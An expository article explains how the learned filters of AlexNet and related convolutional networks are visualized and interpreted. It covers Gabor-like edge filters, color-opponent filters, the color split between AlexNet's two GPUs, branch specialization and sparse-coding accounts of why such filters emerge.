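# Visualizing the learned filters and features of early ImageNet convolutional networks

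## Convolutional networks and the problem of seeing inside them

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images by sliding many small grids of numbers over them. The grids in the first layer work on the pixels, and those in each later layer work on the output of the layer below. The numbers start out random, and training on labeled examples adjusts them until the program's answers are mostly right. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network of this kind that had just won the main yearly contest in recognizing objects in photographs. Other researchers came to call the network AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky.

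AlexNet has about 60 million learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can print them all, but would learn almost nothing from the printout. Researchers therefore turned to feature visualizations, which are pictures meant to show what some part of a network responds to. The oldest kind is a drawing of the weights. It works well for the first layer but fails for every layer above it, and a very small example shows why.

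### A filter with two weights

Take a row of eight pixels in which 1 stands for white and 0 for black:

1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1

Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, builds a small image out of rows like this one and runs a filter with the weights 1 and −1 over it. A filter, or kernel, is the small grid of weights that slides. Place this one over the first two pixels, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it and add the products: 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Move one pixel to the right and do the same again. The filter fits in seven positions, and the seven results are

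0 1 0 0 0 −1 0

This row of results is the filter's feature map. It is 0 where two neighboring pixels match, 1 where white changes to black and −1 where black changes to white, so the filter detects vertical edges. (If the image is turned on its side, every result is 0.) Because the same two weights apply at every position, an edge produces the same response wherever it lies in the row. A single number in the feature map is the response of a unit, or neuron. Many authors also use "unit" for the whole feature map when the position doesn't matter.

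Three further operations each discard some information. After filtering, AlexNet applies the function max(0, x), known as ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative responses to zero. The map becomes 0 1 0 0 0 0 0, so the second edge no longer appears. A network needs a second filter, with weights −1 and 1, to detect both edges.

The next step, max pooling, keeps only the largest response in each small neighborhood. In AlexNet, each neighborhood is three responses wide and starts two responses after the previous one. Pooling the row above this way leaves 1 0 0, which shows that there is an edge near the left end but not its exact position.

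The last operation sets the stride, which is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The filter above had a stride of 1. With a stride of 2, it would land on pixels one and two, then three and four, and so on. Both edges in this row fall between those pairs, so the feature map would be 0 0 0 0. If the whole row shifted one pixel to the right, with another white pixel added at the left, the same filter at the same stride would give 0 1 0 −1, detecting both edges. Filters wider than their stride overlap, which reduces this problem, but a large stride can still make a response depend on where a pattern is. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, which drew criticism a year later.

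A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow quickly with depth, even when all the filters are small. In the example above, a unit in the first feature map has a receptive field of two pixels, and a unit in the pooled row has a receptive field of four. If a second filter with two weights slid over the pooled row, each unit in the resulting feature map would have a receptive field of six of the eight pixels.

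### AlexNet in outline

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labeled photographs. The yearly contest used a subset of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and another 150,000 images for testing. AlexNet takes a color image 224 pixels on a side and outputs a probability for each of the 1,000 classes. It has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional, with filters that slide across their input. The other three are fully connected, so each unit has a separate weight for every unit in the layer below.

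The table gives the filter counts and sizes from the paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues. The receptive fields are calculated from the filter sizes, strides and pooling.

| Convolutional layer | Number of filters | Size of each filter | What the weights multiply | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | red, green and blue pixel values | 11 × 11 |
| 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 48 feature maps from layer 1 | 51 × 51 |
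| 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | all 256 feature maps from layer 2 | 99 × 99 |
| 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 192 feature maps from layer 3 | 131 × 131 |
| 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 192 feature maps from layer 4 | 163 × 163 |

The third number in each size is the depth of the filter. A color image is really three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a first-layer filter has a separate set of weights for each grid. In the same way, a filter higher up has a separate set of weights for every feature map it draws on. (The second layer's filters draw on 48 maps instead of all 96 because the network ran in two halves on two processors.)

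Each first-layer feature map is 55 units on a side, so the layer has 290,400 units. The 2012 paper gives 253,440, an error that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton corrected in a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

The contest scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. The team, under the name SuperVision, got 15.3%, and the runner-up, a group from Tokyo called ISI, got 26.2%. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger part of ImageNet. A single network with the layout in the table had an error of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's. The results table on the ImageNet site also lists a SuperVision entry that used only the supplied training data, at 16.4%, and some later papers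 quote that number instead. The organizers' analysis, also on the ImageNet site, found SuperVision ahead of ISI in nearly all categories, so the lead did not come from a few easy classes. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, puts the winning error at 2.25% by 2017, when the organizers retired the classification contest.

ISI's entry combined the scores of several classifiers, each using hand-designed descriptions of image patches, so its builders knew what its features measured. AlexNet's builders chose the number and sizes of its filters, but training determined the filters' weights, so what the filters measured could only be discovered afterwards.

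### Why the first layer makes a picture and the second does not

Finding out is easy for the first layer. A filter there has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, and each one multiplies the red, green or blue value of a particular pixel, so the weights can be shown as a color image 11 pixels on a side. They only need to be rescaled first, because some may be negative and a screen can't display negative brightness. Usually zero becomes a middle gray, with positive weights brighter and negative ones darker. The two-weight filter from before then becomes a white square next to a black one, which looks like the edge it detects.

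That resemblance is no accident. A first-layer unit's response, before ReLU, is the sum

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆₃x₃₆₃

plus a constant, where the w's are the weights and the x's are the pixel values in the patch. Compare all the patches with the same overall contrast, that is, the same sum of squared pixel values. A standard inequality, that of Cauchy and Schwarz, guarantees that r is largest when the x's are proportional to the w's, which means when the patch is a copy of the filter. (AlexNet subtracts the average training image from its input, so its pixel values can be negative just as the weights can.) A drawing of a first-layer filter therefore does two jobs. It records what the unit computes, completely apart from the constant, and it shows the patch that excites the unit most.

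Second-layer filters are harder to display. Each has 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights, with 48 numbers at each of its 25 positions where a pixel has three, so it can't be shown directly as a color image. One could print each filter as 48 separate gray squares, or 12,288 for the whole layer, but a square would show only that the filter gives, say, a high weight to feature map 17 in its upper left corner. To make sense of that, a reader has to know what map 17 responds to and then mentally combine it with the other 47 maps.

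If the layers only multiplied and added, one could substitute the first layer's sums into the second layer's, collect the terms and draw the result for each second-layer filter as a single set of 51 × 51 × 3 weights on pixels. ReLU and max pooling come between the two sums and prevent this substitution, as does a further step in AlexNet that scales each response down when other filters respond strongly at the same place.

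For example, the row of eight pixels became 1 0 0 after pooling. The row 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1, with the first edge one pixel further left, also becomes 1 0 0, and so does 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0, which has no second edge. Higher layers respond identically to all three rows because they receive the same pooled values. A picture of what excites a second-layer unit would have to show all three. A fixed set of weights on pixels can't express which pixels matter and by how much, because that depends on the input image.

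Only a small part of AlexNet, the 96 filters in its first layer, can be drawn as images. These filters contain 34,848 weights, less than 0.1% of the network's total.

### What people could see before 2013

Visualizing first-layer filters was already routine when AlexNet appeared. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, called visualizing features "common practice" but added that it was mostly limited to the first layer, the only one that maps directly to pixels. The AlexNet paper fits that description. It prints all 96 first-layer filters, mostly stripes and colored blobs, and does not explain how to make such a figure, presumably because readers already knew. The slides that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) showed at the contest workshop, also titled *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, include one headed "96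 learned low-level filters" but none with a similar heading for the higher layers.

Krizhevsky and colleagues had to study the upper layers less directly. The last layer before the output has 4,096 units, so every image produces a list of 4,096 responses. For each of five test images, they found the six training images with the most similar lists. The matches for a dog or an elephant were other dogs and elephants in a variety of poses, generally with little in common pixel by pixel. This is decent evidence that the top of the network responds to something closer to the kind of object than to its outline. But it doesn't show what any one of the 4,096 units contributes, and it doesn't cover layers two to five. A few other methods existed, including a 2009 technique for adjusting an image until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible, but Zeiler and Fergus considered the options for higher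 layers limited.

The network's accuracy also depended on the layers that nobody could visualize. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, the share of images that the network's top guess identified correctly fell by about two percentage points.

Zeiler and Fergus, two researchers at New York University, opened their paper by complaining that there was little insight into how these networks worked inside or why they did so well. They found this unsatisfactory as science and also objected on practical grounds that, without such an understanding, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". The AlexNet paper partly supports them. AlexNet's designers set the constants of the scaling step by checking which values did best on held-out images, and described the pattern of connections between the two halves of the network as something to settle in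 the same way.

It is debatable whether that was a defect. In the prologue to their reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network provides no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought the reviewers were wrong because, given enough data and computation, a general learning procedure beats careful design by people who understand the problem. AlexNet's margin over ISI is strong evidence that features should be learned, but someone still has to choose the size of the filters and the spacing between the positions where they are applied. In 2012, almost the only way to judge those choices was to train the whole network and measure its error. Zeiler and Fergus proposed looking inside the network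 with a procedure they called a deconvnet, which maps a unit's response back through the layers to the pixels.

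## The 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet and their division between two GPUs

Figure 3 of the AlexNet paper shows all 96 first-layer filters as small color tiles, in six rows of sixteen. Most tiles in the top three rows contain black-and-white stripes that vary in angle and spacing from tile to tile. The bottom three rows hold mainly soft patches of color, such as orange beside blue or green beside magenta. Both kinds emerged during training. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew the starting weights at random from a normal distribution centered on zero, so before training every tile would have looked like colored static.

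AlexNet ran on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. The figure places the 48 filters from the first GPU above the 48 from the second, without sorting them by color. Both sets received the same color photographs. Several later experiments have narrowed down why nearly all the color appears in one GPU's filters, but part of the answer is still guesswork.

### From weights to tiles

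To draw a filter, one has to turn its 363 weights into brightnesses between 0 and 1. A common rule stretches each tile separately:

brightness = (w − w_min) / (w_max − w_min)

Here w is a weight, and w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights in that filter. The same rule applies to the red, green and blue weights, so a pixel with a high red weight and low green and blue weights appears red.

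This stretching hides how strong a filter is. Suppose one filter's weights run from −0.3 to 0.3 and another's are exactly a tenth as large. Their tiles look identical, although the second filter's responses are ten times weaker. (It could still matter just as much, because the second layer can multiply its responses by larger weights.)

Stretching can also change which brightness represents a weight of zero. When the weights run from −0.3 to 0.3, zero becomes middle gray. When they run from −0.05 to 0.25, zero becomes a very dark gray with a brightness of 0.17, and middle gray represents a weight of 0.1, so some dark pixels in that tile represent positive weights.

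Another option is to divide each filter's weights by its largest absolute weight and center them on middle gray. This keeps zero at middle gray but still hides the filter's strength. Using a single scale for all 96 tiles preserves their relative strengths, but the weakest filters fade to a flat gray with no visible pattern. Stretching each tile separately, by contrast, makes a filter that training has hardly changed appear as vivid noise, as eye-catching as the best-formed stripes.

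The AlexNet paper doesn't give the rule used to convert filter weights to pixel values in its Figure 3, so the figure is good evidence for the patterns in the filters but not for how strongly any filter responds compared with its neighbors.

### Striped filters

The usual mathematical description of the striped tiles is the Gabor filter, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor. It is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped bump, so that the stripes fade out away from the center:

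g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Here x and y are pixel coordinates measured from the center of the tile. The angle θ sets the direction of the stripes, and λ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next. The width of the bump is σ, and γ sets its shape, with values below 1 making the stripes longer. Changing the phase φ slides the stripes sideways under the bump.

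On an 11 × 11 grid, x and y run from −5 to 5. Choose a spacing λ of 6 pixels and a width σ of 2, with γ = 1 and both angles zero, so that x′ is just x and y′ is just y. At the center the bump and the wave both equal 1, so the weight is 1. Two pixels to the right, the bump has dropped to 0.61 and the wave to −0.5, which makes the weight −0.30. Five of the eleven rows come out like this:

| y | x = −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
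|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.32 | −0.30 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 and −4 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Drawn as a tile, this filter appears as a bright vertical bar three pixels wide with a dark bar on each side. The bars fade to gray toward the tile's edges.

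The filter's response depends strongly on the orientation and position of a pattern. One patch that produces a strong response has vertical stripes that are light (+1) where the filter's weights are positive and dark (−1) where they are negative. Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the products gives 16.5. If the same stripes are horizontal, the response is only 0.4. Moving the vertical stripes three pixels sideways swaps light and dark, so the response becomes −16.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

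Other settings produce the rest of the family. Setting θ to 90° makes the stripes horizontal. Setting φ to 90° puts a bright bar beside a dark one, which makes an edge detector similar to the two-weight filter 1, −1, but broader and smoother. Using the same g for the red, green and blue weights gives black-and-white stripes. Multiplying g by 1 for red and by −0.5 for green and blue gives stripes that alternate between red and cyan.

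Learned filters only approximate the formula, and some don't resemble it at all. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2026), a statistics paper first posted in December 2025, sorts 64 learned AlexNet filters into six categories, including "single-edge", "multi-edge" and "eye". The paper mainly tests whether the spread of a filter's responses across many images fits a family of symmetric, single-peaked curves that statisticians use to model images.

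For everyday photographs, 94.5% of the distributions of outputs from filters built with the Gabor formula fitted the curves closely, compared with 58.2% for the learned filters. Among the learned filters, the single-edge and multi-edge ones came closest, while the other categories more often had lopsided distributions or several peaks. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the filters' outputs and not their shapes, but it suggests that the striped filters behave much like Gabor filters and that the others aren't just poor copies of them.

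Many pictures captioned as AlexNet's filters show 64 tiles instead of 96. They come from the widely used copy of AlexNet supplied with the programming library PyTorch, which follows a later version of the design with 64 first-layer filters and no division between GPUs. These pictures show the same mixture of stripes and color, but the colored and colorless tiles appear in no particular order.

The mixture drew criticism too. Zeiler and Fergus thought that the 2012 filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between.

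### Colored filters

The chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning calls the remaining tiles "color-opponent blobs". One color excites a color-opponent filter, and a roughly opposite color suppresses it.

Before the bias and ReLU are applied, a first-layer unit's response changes sign when every pixel value does. Because AlexNet subtracts the average training image from its input, changing those signs turns orange into blue. A filter excited by orange must therefore be suppressed equally strongly by blue. The open questions were how many of the filters respond to color and which pairs of colors they use.

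Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, described each filter's preference by its direction in a color space whose axes they derived from the pixels of the training photographs. One axis ran from dark to light, and the other two represented color. They trained 34 new copies of AlexNet and examined them along with an existing one. The first-layer filters fell into two groups of about equal size, one responding mainly to color and the other mainly to light and dark.

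The color filters clustered around two directions, roughly at right angles. This is an efficient code, because in photographs a pixel's value along one direction does little to predict its value along the other. Flachot and Gegenfurtner compared the arrangement to color cells in the primate thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. But the clusters were broad, and the two directions stood out only when the filters of all 35 copies of AlexNet were plotted together. A single copy has many color filters that point between the two directions.

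Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, used a stricter test from the study of living nerve cells. They first recorded a unit's response to a black image. They called the unit color-opponent if some hues raised its response above that baseline and others lowered it below. They called it spatially opponent if striped gratings of various angles, spacings and phases did the same. A unit that passed both tests was double opponent.

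Their networks were much smaller than AlexNet, with a deliberately narrow second layer, and most were trained to classify 32-pixel images into ten classes. The study is useful because it includes many controls, spread over 2,490 trained networks.

In one control, Harris and colleagues randomly shuffled the red, green and blue values of each training image. Most of the color-opponent units disappeared, while spatially opponent ones remained. Color filters therefore seem to depend on objects having consistent colors across images, because a detector for red is of little use in recognizing ripe tomatoes if they are as likely to be blue or green.

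As another control, Harris and colleagues tested untrained networks with ordinary random starting weights. They found no opponent units and concluded that training creates all of the opponency. Their definition of an opponent unit may partly explain this result. ReLU never outputs less than zero, so a unit that outputs zero for a black image cannot go lower and can't count as opponent, whatever its weights are. In a more informative follow-up, they gave networks random weights with the same average and spread as a trained network's weights. Some opponency appeared, though without the layer-by-layer pattern that training produced. Weights of the right size therefore produce part of the effect even without training.

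Most of their color-opponent units were also spatially opponent, and some tiles in the lower half of AlexNet's Figure 3 have colored stripes. The division between stripes and blobs is therefore not sharp. Measurements on AlexNet confirm that the two families exist, but a single filter can respond to both color and edges.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to AlexNet. When Harris and colleagues trained their networks on 128 × 128-pixel ImageNet photographs, the networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy and generally had a smaller share of opponent units than those trained on the small pictures.

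### One network on two GPUs

Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet between two GPUs because it didn't fit on one. Their GTX 580 GPUs had only 3 gigabytes of memory each. They put half of each layer's filters on each GPU. Moving results between the GPUs took time, so they let the two halves exchange results only at certain layers.

Both halves of the first layer receive the whole image, with all three color channels. Second-layer filters take input only from the feature maps on their own GPU. Third-layer filters take input from both GPUs, and the halves separate again after that layer.

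During training, the filters on one GPU became largely colorless and those on the other largely colored, although nothing in the design assigns color to either GPU. The two halves had the same number of filters, the same input, and starting weights drawn from the same random distribution. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that this split appeared in every run, whatever the starting weights, and that only the GPU holding the colored filters changed.

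In 32 of the 35 copies that Flachot and Gegenfurtner studied, the separation was significantly stronger than chance would produce, and in many it was nearly perfect. The tendency is very strong, though "every run" is a slight exaggeration, at least for networks that other people train.

It is less clear whether the separation helps the network. Among the 35 copies, those with cleaner separation tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. But the accuracies were all within half a percentage point of each other, so any benefit is small, and the correlation doesn't show which caused which.

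In the AlexNet paper, the two-GPU network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-GPU network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split, because the two-GPU network also had more filters. A fair test would need an undivided network with the same number of filters, which would not have fitted on one of the GPUs.

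### Splits in other networks

For nearly a decade the division remained a curiosity that few papers discussed. In *Branch Specialization*, an article in the Circuits thread, a series on the inner workings of image networks, Voss and colleagues (2021) argued that it was an example of a general phenomenon. They defined a branch as any sequence of layers that runs alongside others without access to their results. In branch specialization, related features gather in the same branch, though they could have been scattered across all of them.

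Voss and colleagues found the same separation of colorless stripes from coarse color patterns when they retrained AlexNet and when they divided the first few layers of networks with other designs. It also appeared when they trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. The article doesn't report how many networks they trained or how clean each separation was, so its evidence for consistency is weaker than the count of 32 in 35. But the results show that the split isn't specific to one design or one set of photographs.

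They then asked whether a network without branches has the same division in a hidden form. In an undivided network, each second-layer filter is free to draw on every first-layer filter. It might still give large weights to some kinds and small weights to others. The following made-up table shows an extreme case, with the size of the weight between each pair of filters:

| | Stripe filter 1 | Stripe filter 2 | Color filter 1 | Color filter 2 |
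|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer filter A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second-layer filter B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second-layer filter C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second-layer filter D | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Subtracting the average, 2, from every entry in the table leaves +1 or −1. The whole table can then be described by two lists, one for the rows and one for the columns, both +1, +1, −1, −1. Each entry is its row's number times its column's number. The lists also separate the two groups of filters, with +1 for the stripe filters and −1 for the color filters.

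Singular value decomposition finds pairs of lists like these in any table of numbers. It first finds the pair that accounts for the most of the table, then the pair that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on.

Voss and colleagues applied this method to the first two layers of InceptionV1, a Google network that has no branches at that stage. They used the absolute values of the weights, so only the strength of a connection counted, not whether it excites or suppresses. The first pair of lists separated the colored filters from the black-and-white ones. The second appeared to order the filters by frequency (how fine or coarse their patterns are). A copy of InceptionV1 trained on Places gave the same result.

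Color thus seems to be the main way connections divide, even when nothing forces them to. If so, cutting the network in two only makes an existing division visible. The interpretation of the two factors is tentative, however. Voss and colleagues named them by looking at where the filters fell, and their plots label them "color?" and "frequency?". The article also doesn't mention subtracting an average first. Without that step, the first pair of lists for a table of absolute values never mixes positive and negative numbers, and it could separate color from black and white simply because one kind of filter has larger weights overall. But the article's credits describe the experiment as a principal component analysis, which normally includes the subtraction, so this objection may well not apply.

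The analysis led to the prediction that if filters divide first by color and second by frequency, a network with four branches should divide them by both. Voss and colleagues trained a small network on ImageNet with four branches in its first layer. One branch had high-frequency black-and-white patterns, another had mostly black-and-white patterns of medium frequency, a third had colored patterns of medium frequency, and the last had low-frequency colored patterns. They trained only one such network and judged the result by eye, but it is some evidence for the prediction because the branches could have divided in many other ways, such as by the angle of the stripes.

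Specialization also appears in later layers, although in AlexNet's later layers it is too weak to distinguish confidently from noise. In InceptionV1, most later layers have four branches, and the smallest branch often contains almost only one kind of feature. In one early layer, all nine units that distinguish black-and-white areas from colored ones are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the nine had been placed at random, the chance of them all being in that branch would be less than one in 100 million.

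The calculation assumes that the categories were defined before anyone looked at the branches, but such categories don't quite arise that way. This branch also has the largest filters, 5 × 5, which may suit some features better. Voss and colleagues raised this second problem and answered that the 5 × 5 branch in the next layer holds all 30 of that layer's curve-related features but no comparable group of color units, although the two layers contain similar features. If filter size were the whole explanation, the two branches should have collected similar features.

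To explain this, Voss and colleagues proposed a feedback loop during training. Suppose one half of AlexNet happens to start with slightly better color filters. The second-layer filters in that half receive more color information, so training increases the weights they give to it. Training adjusts each first-layer filter according to how the layers above use its output. Once the second layer in this half makes good use of color, training pushes its first-layer filters toward color more strongly than those in the other half, and the gap widens. Voss and colleagues offered the loop as an intuition and labeled their diagram of it "hypothetical".

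### Thirty-two streams

Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, divided AlexNet into many more streams than the original two to study why neighboring cells in the primate visual cortex often prefer similar colors or edges. The first layer of the modified network has 64 filters in 32 separate streams of two filters each. The streams merge in pairs from one layer to the next, leaving 16 in the second layer, eight in the third, four in the fourth and two in the fifth.

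Tamura trained 16 of these networks on ImageNet from different random starts and measured every first-layer filter with two indices. The color index uses the correlations between a filter's red, green and blue weights:

color index = 0.5 − 0.5 × r_min

where r_min is the lowest of the three correlations. Black-and-white stripes have identical weights in all three colors, so r_min is 1 and the index is 0. In the red-and-cyan stripes from before, the red weights are high exactly where the green ones are low. That makes r_min −1 and the index 1.

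The orientation index measures how much a filter's strength is concentrated at one stripe orientation. Tamura computed the filter's strength at six orientations, 30° apart, and treated each as an arrow whose length is the strength and whose angle is twice the orientation, since stripes at 0° and 180° are the same. The index is the length of the arrows' vector sum divided by the sum of their lengths. A filter with a single orientation scores 1, and a filter equally strong at all six scores 0 because the arrows cancel. The formula printed in the paper subtracts this ratio from 1, which would give striped filters low scores, but they have high scores in Tamura's reported results.

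In the network that the paper shows in detail, many filters in the first 16 streams were striped and those in the other 16 were colored. These two groups of streams don't meet until after the last convolutional layer, so AlexNet's division reappeared between the groups that stay separate the longest. Some individual streams also had two similar filters. Both filters in one stream preferred almost exactly vertical stripes, with orientation indices of 0.84 and 0.85 and color indices near zero. Both filters in another preferred magenta. In a third stream, however, one filter preferred orange and the other cyan.

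The stripes of the two vertical filters were 154° out of phase, so one filter was bright roughly where the other was dark. ReLU discards negative responses, as the Gabor example showed, so a pair like this preserves information that a single filter would lose.

To test the pattern across all 16 networks, Tamura defined the distance between two filters by where their streams merge. The distance is 0 if the filters are in the same stream, 1 if their streams first merge in the second layer, and 5 if their streams stay separate through all five layers. In every network, filters at smaller distances had more similar orientation and color indices. Preferred orientation and hue varied with distance less consistently, with significant effects in eleven networks for orientation and eight for hue.

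Each second-layer filter draws on four first-layer filters, two from each of two streams, so filters at distance 0 and distance 1 feed the same second-layer filters. If shared destinations make filters alike, filters at these two distances should be about equally similar. Tamura found this for both indices and both preferences, with differences appearing only from distance 2 or 3 onward. Shared inputs can't explain this, because every first-layer filter receives the same image.

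Tamura trained eight networks in which all 32 streams stayed separate through the five convolutional layers. Filters in the same stream were still more alike than filters from different streams, so this similarity did not require merging the streams. Many filters in these networks stayed flat, with no pattern, and when one filter in a stream was flat, so was its partner. In eight other networks with a quarter as many filters, partners resembled each other less.

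Tamura also tested whether the similarity matters for recognizing objects by switching off one stream at a time. In one network, top-5 accuracy fell from 44.9% to between 35.3% and 43.9%, depending on the stream. The loss tended to be larger when the two filters in the stream had similar indices. The correlation between the difference in index and the loss averaged −0.27 for orientation and −0.34 for color, and was significant in five and seven of the 16 networks, respectively. Whether the two filters preferred the same orientation or the same hue made no detectable difference to the loss.

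From this Tamura concluded that filters with similar degrees of selectivity must share a stream for the network to perform best. The deletion tests show that some streams matter more than others and that the important ones tend to contain well-matched filters, but they don't establish that the matching itself helps. Those streams may simply have received better filters. Showing that matching helps would require forcing unlike filters to share a stream throughout training and checking whether the finished network did worse.

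The networks also performed poorly, with a top-5 error of about 55%, against 18.2% for a single AlexNet. Tamura warns against extending the conclusion to other networks for that reason. Dividing a network this finely evidently reduces its accuracy a great deal, however the filters adapt.

Together with the earlier results, Tamura's measurements favor the view that first-layer filters become alike when they feed the same second-layer filters. The undivided InceptionV1 also supports this view, since its second layer tends to combine color with color and stripes with stripes even though it has access to both. The number of pieces a layer is divided into also seems to determine how specific the sorting is. Filters sort by color with two pieces, by color and fineness with four, and to some extent by individual orientations and hues with 32.

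None of these experiments tests the feedback loop, a further claim about how the filters develop, because all of them examined finished networks. Something must magnify chance differences during training, because AlexNet's two halves start out equivalent and end up different, and the half that gets the color varies from run to run. A loop between the first and second layers would do that, but other mechanisms might too, and Tamura describes the mechanism as unclear. One could save the weights every few thousand steps and check whether color in the first layer and the use of color in the second grow together. A more direct test would be to put a few color filters in one half before training and count how often that half ends up with the color.

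Even if the loop were confirmed, it would explain only why similar filters group together, not why they separate by color before the fineness or direction of their stripes.

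## Why training on photographs produces edge and color filters

In the 1990s, researchers studying cells in the visual cortex obtained striped filters by training programs on unlabeled photographs. Object labels therefore can't fully explain why the first layer learns edge and color detectors.

### Edge filters without labels

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1962 that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge or bar only at a certain angle and in a certain small part of the visual field. Neuroscientists call the most straightforward of these cells "simple cells." *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues, 2021) describes the Gabor filter as an established model of a simple cell, so the same formula describes both these cells and AlexNet's stripes. Bell and Sejnowski credit the neuroscientist Horace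 Barlow with putting the question most succinctly: "Why do we have edge detectors?"

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that such cells suit the structure of natural scenes. They conjectured that a few patterns out of a large set are enough to describe any one image, and they searched for a set with this property by minimizing

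E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + β Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here I is a patch of a photograph, each φᵢ is a pattern the size of the patch, and aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the description. The first term is the squared error of the description, summed over all pixels. The second term penalizes descriptions that use many patterns at once. β sets the balance between accuracy and sparseness, and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values.

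One of their choices for S was log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, a description that uses two patterns in amounts 1 and 1 has a penalty of 1.39. A description with amounts 1.41 and 0 has the same sum of squares but a penalty of only 1.10, so it is chosen if both are equally accurate.

Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns, each 16 × 16 pixels, and patches from ten landscape photographs. For each patch, their program found the amounts that minimized E, and every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns to lower E. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were small stripes of various angles, widths and positions. On average they were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

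Principal component analysis, an older method, doesn't produce such stripes. It finds the pattern along which patches vary most, then, of those at right angles to it, the one along which they vary most, and so on. For photographs, these components are roughly waves that fill the whole patch, with the coarsest first. Olshausen and Field pointed out that scrambling the positions of the waves in a photograph removes its edges but leaves its principal components looking the same. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, and an edge involves many pixels lining up at once.

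Bell and Sejnowski obtained filters resembling simple cells with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are as independent as possible. In practice, this usually means finding outputs whose distribution is far from the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. A common measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the outputs, after rescaling them to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, minus 3. A Gaussian distribution scores 0. A filter that outputs 0 for 90% of patches, and 3.16 or −3.16 equally often for the rest, scores 7. Edge detectors are closer to this filter than to a Gaussian, because most patches have no edge at the right place and angle.

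ICA normally starts by whitening the patches, which means combining and rescaling the pixel values until the results are uncorrelated and equally variable. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) explains that many sets of filters do this equally well. Rotating a whitening set, which means replacing its filters with certain mixtures of one another, produces another whitening set. A random rotation gives filters with no recognizable shape. ICA picks the rotation whose outputs are most independent, and the resulting filters are localized and oriented.

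In the tests by Eichhorn and colleagues, principal components and ICA filters were both color-opponent, but only the ICA filters detected edges. Correlations between pairs of pixel values are therefore enough to produce color opponency, while edge detectors depend on more complicated structure.

The benefit of edge detectors is less clear. Barlow had suggested that early vision removes redundancy, since neighboring pixels mostly repeat each other. Eichhorn and colleagues found that ICA removed only about 3% more redundancy than a random whitening. A two-parameter model that ignored the filters' shapes also fitted the patches better than ICA's model did. Redundancy reduction is therefore a weak reason for a brain to prefer edge detectors over other whitening filters, though edge detectors may have other uses.

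The neuroscientist Dario Ringach found important differences between ICA's filters and simple cells in the macaque brain, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, a paper on how cells combine the views of the two eyes.

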